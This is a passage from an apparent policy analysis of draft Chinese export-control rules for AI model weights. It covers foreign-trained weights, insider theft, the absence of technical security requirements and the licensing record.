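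It is less clear whether the rule covers weights trained abroad. Chinese companies do much of their most advanced training on rented foreign chips, according to Graylin and colleagues. The ministry's test is whether technology moves out of China, and weights trained on a rented server in another country have never been in China. The training code probably was, so sending it abroad could require a licence. The weights are the most valuable file, but they might fall outside the rule even though they are stored on someone else's machine.

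An employee who sold a restricted checkpoint to a foreign laboratory would break the export rules as well as trade-secret law, and might be banned from leaving China under the exit regulation of September 2026. This adds somewhat to the deterrent, although the employee could already go to prison for the theft. An intruder working from abroad would ignore the licensing requirement. The export rules would not apply to a ByteDance engineer who took a checkpoint to a competitor in Beijing, because the checkpoint would not leave the country.

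The ministry's questions and answers and the two law firms' accounts of the draft describe no general duty to protect weights technically, such as a requirement to encrypt checkpoints, limit who can copy them, record access or have outsiders test the defences. The nearest thing is the phrase "necessary security measures", which sets no technical standard. Taking such measures is a condition for excluding small amounts of important data from one ground of control, so a developer that took none would have to apply for a licence but would not be breaking the rule.

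The Data Security Law already requires developers to protect their data, and officials reviewing a licence application could ask how the foreign recipient would guard the weights. If officials regularly refused licences over poor security, companies would improve their security. But outsiders may never learn whether this happens because, according to the Mondaq guide, the authorities offer no public way to look up licensing decisions.

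The catalogue's record gives some reason for doubt. In 2020 the ministries added technology for personalised recommendations, in wording that could cover the algorithms of many internet companies. Five years later, the Mondaq guide reported that few companies had submitted applications that were formally accepted for review. It attributes the general shortage of licence applications partly to vague definitions and companies' poor understanding of the rules. The new parameter and compute thresholds are much clearer, so AI developers would find it harder to overlook them, but the top-ten test could cause the same confusion.

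It is also uncertain whether the exclusion for public technology would cover Moonshot's unfiltered weights if a thief posted them on a public website. The ministry's examples are open-source releases and academic papers, which suggests that the owner must have chosen to publish. If so, officials could still forbid Chinese companies to send the stolen file abroad, but by then people abroad would already have it.
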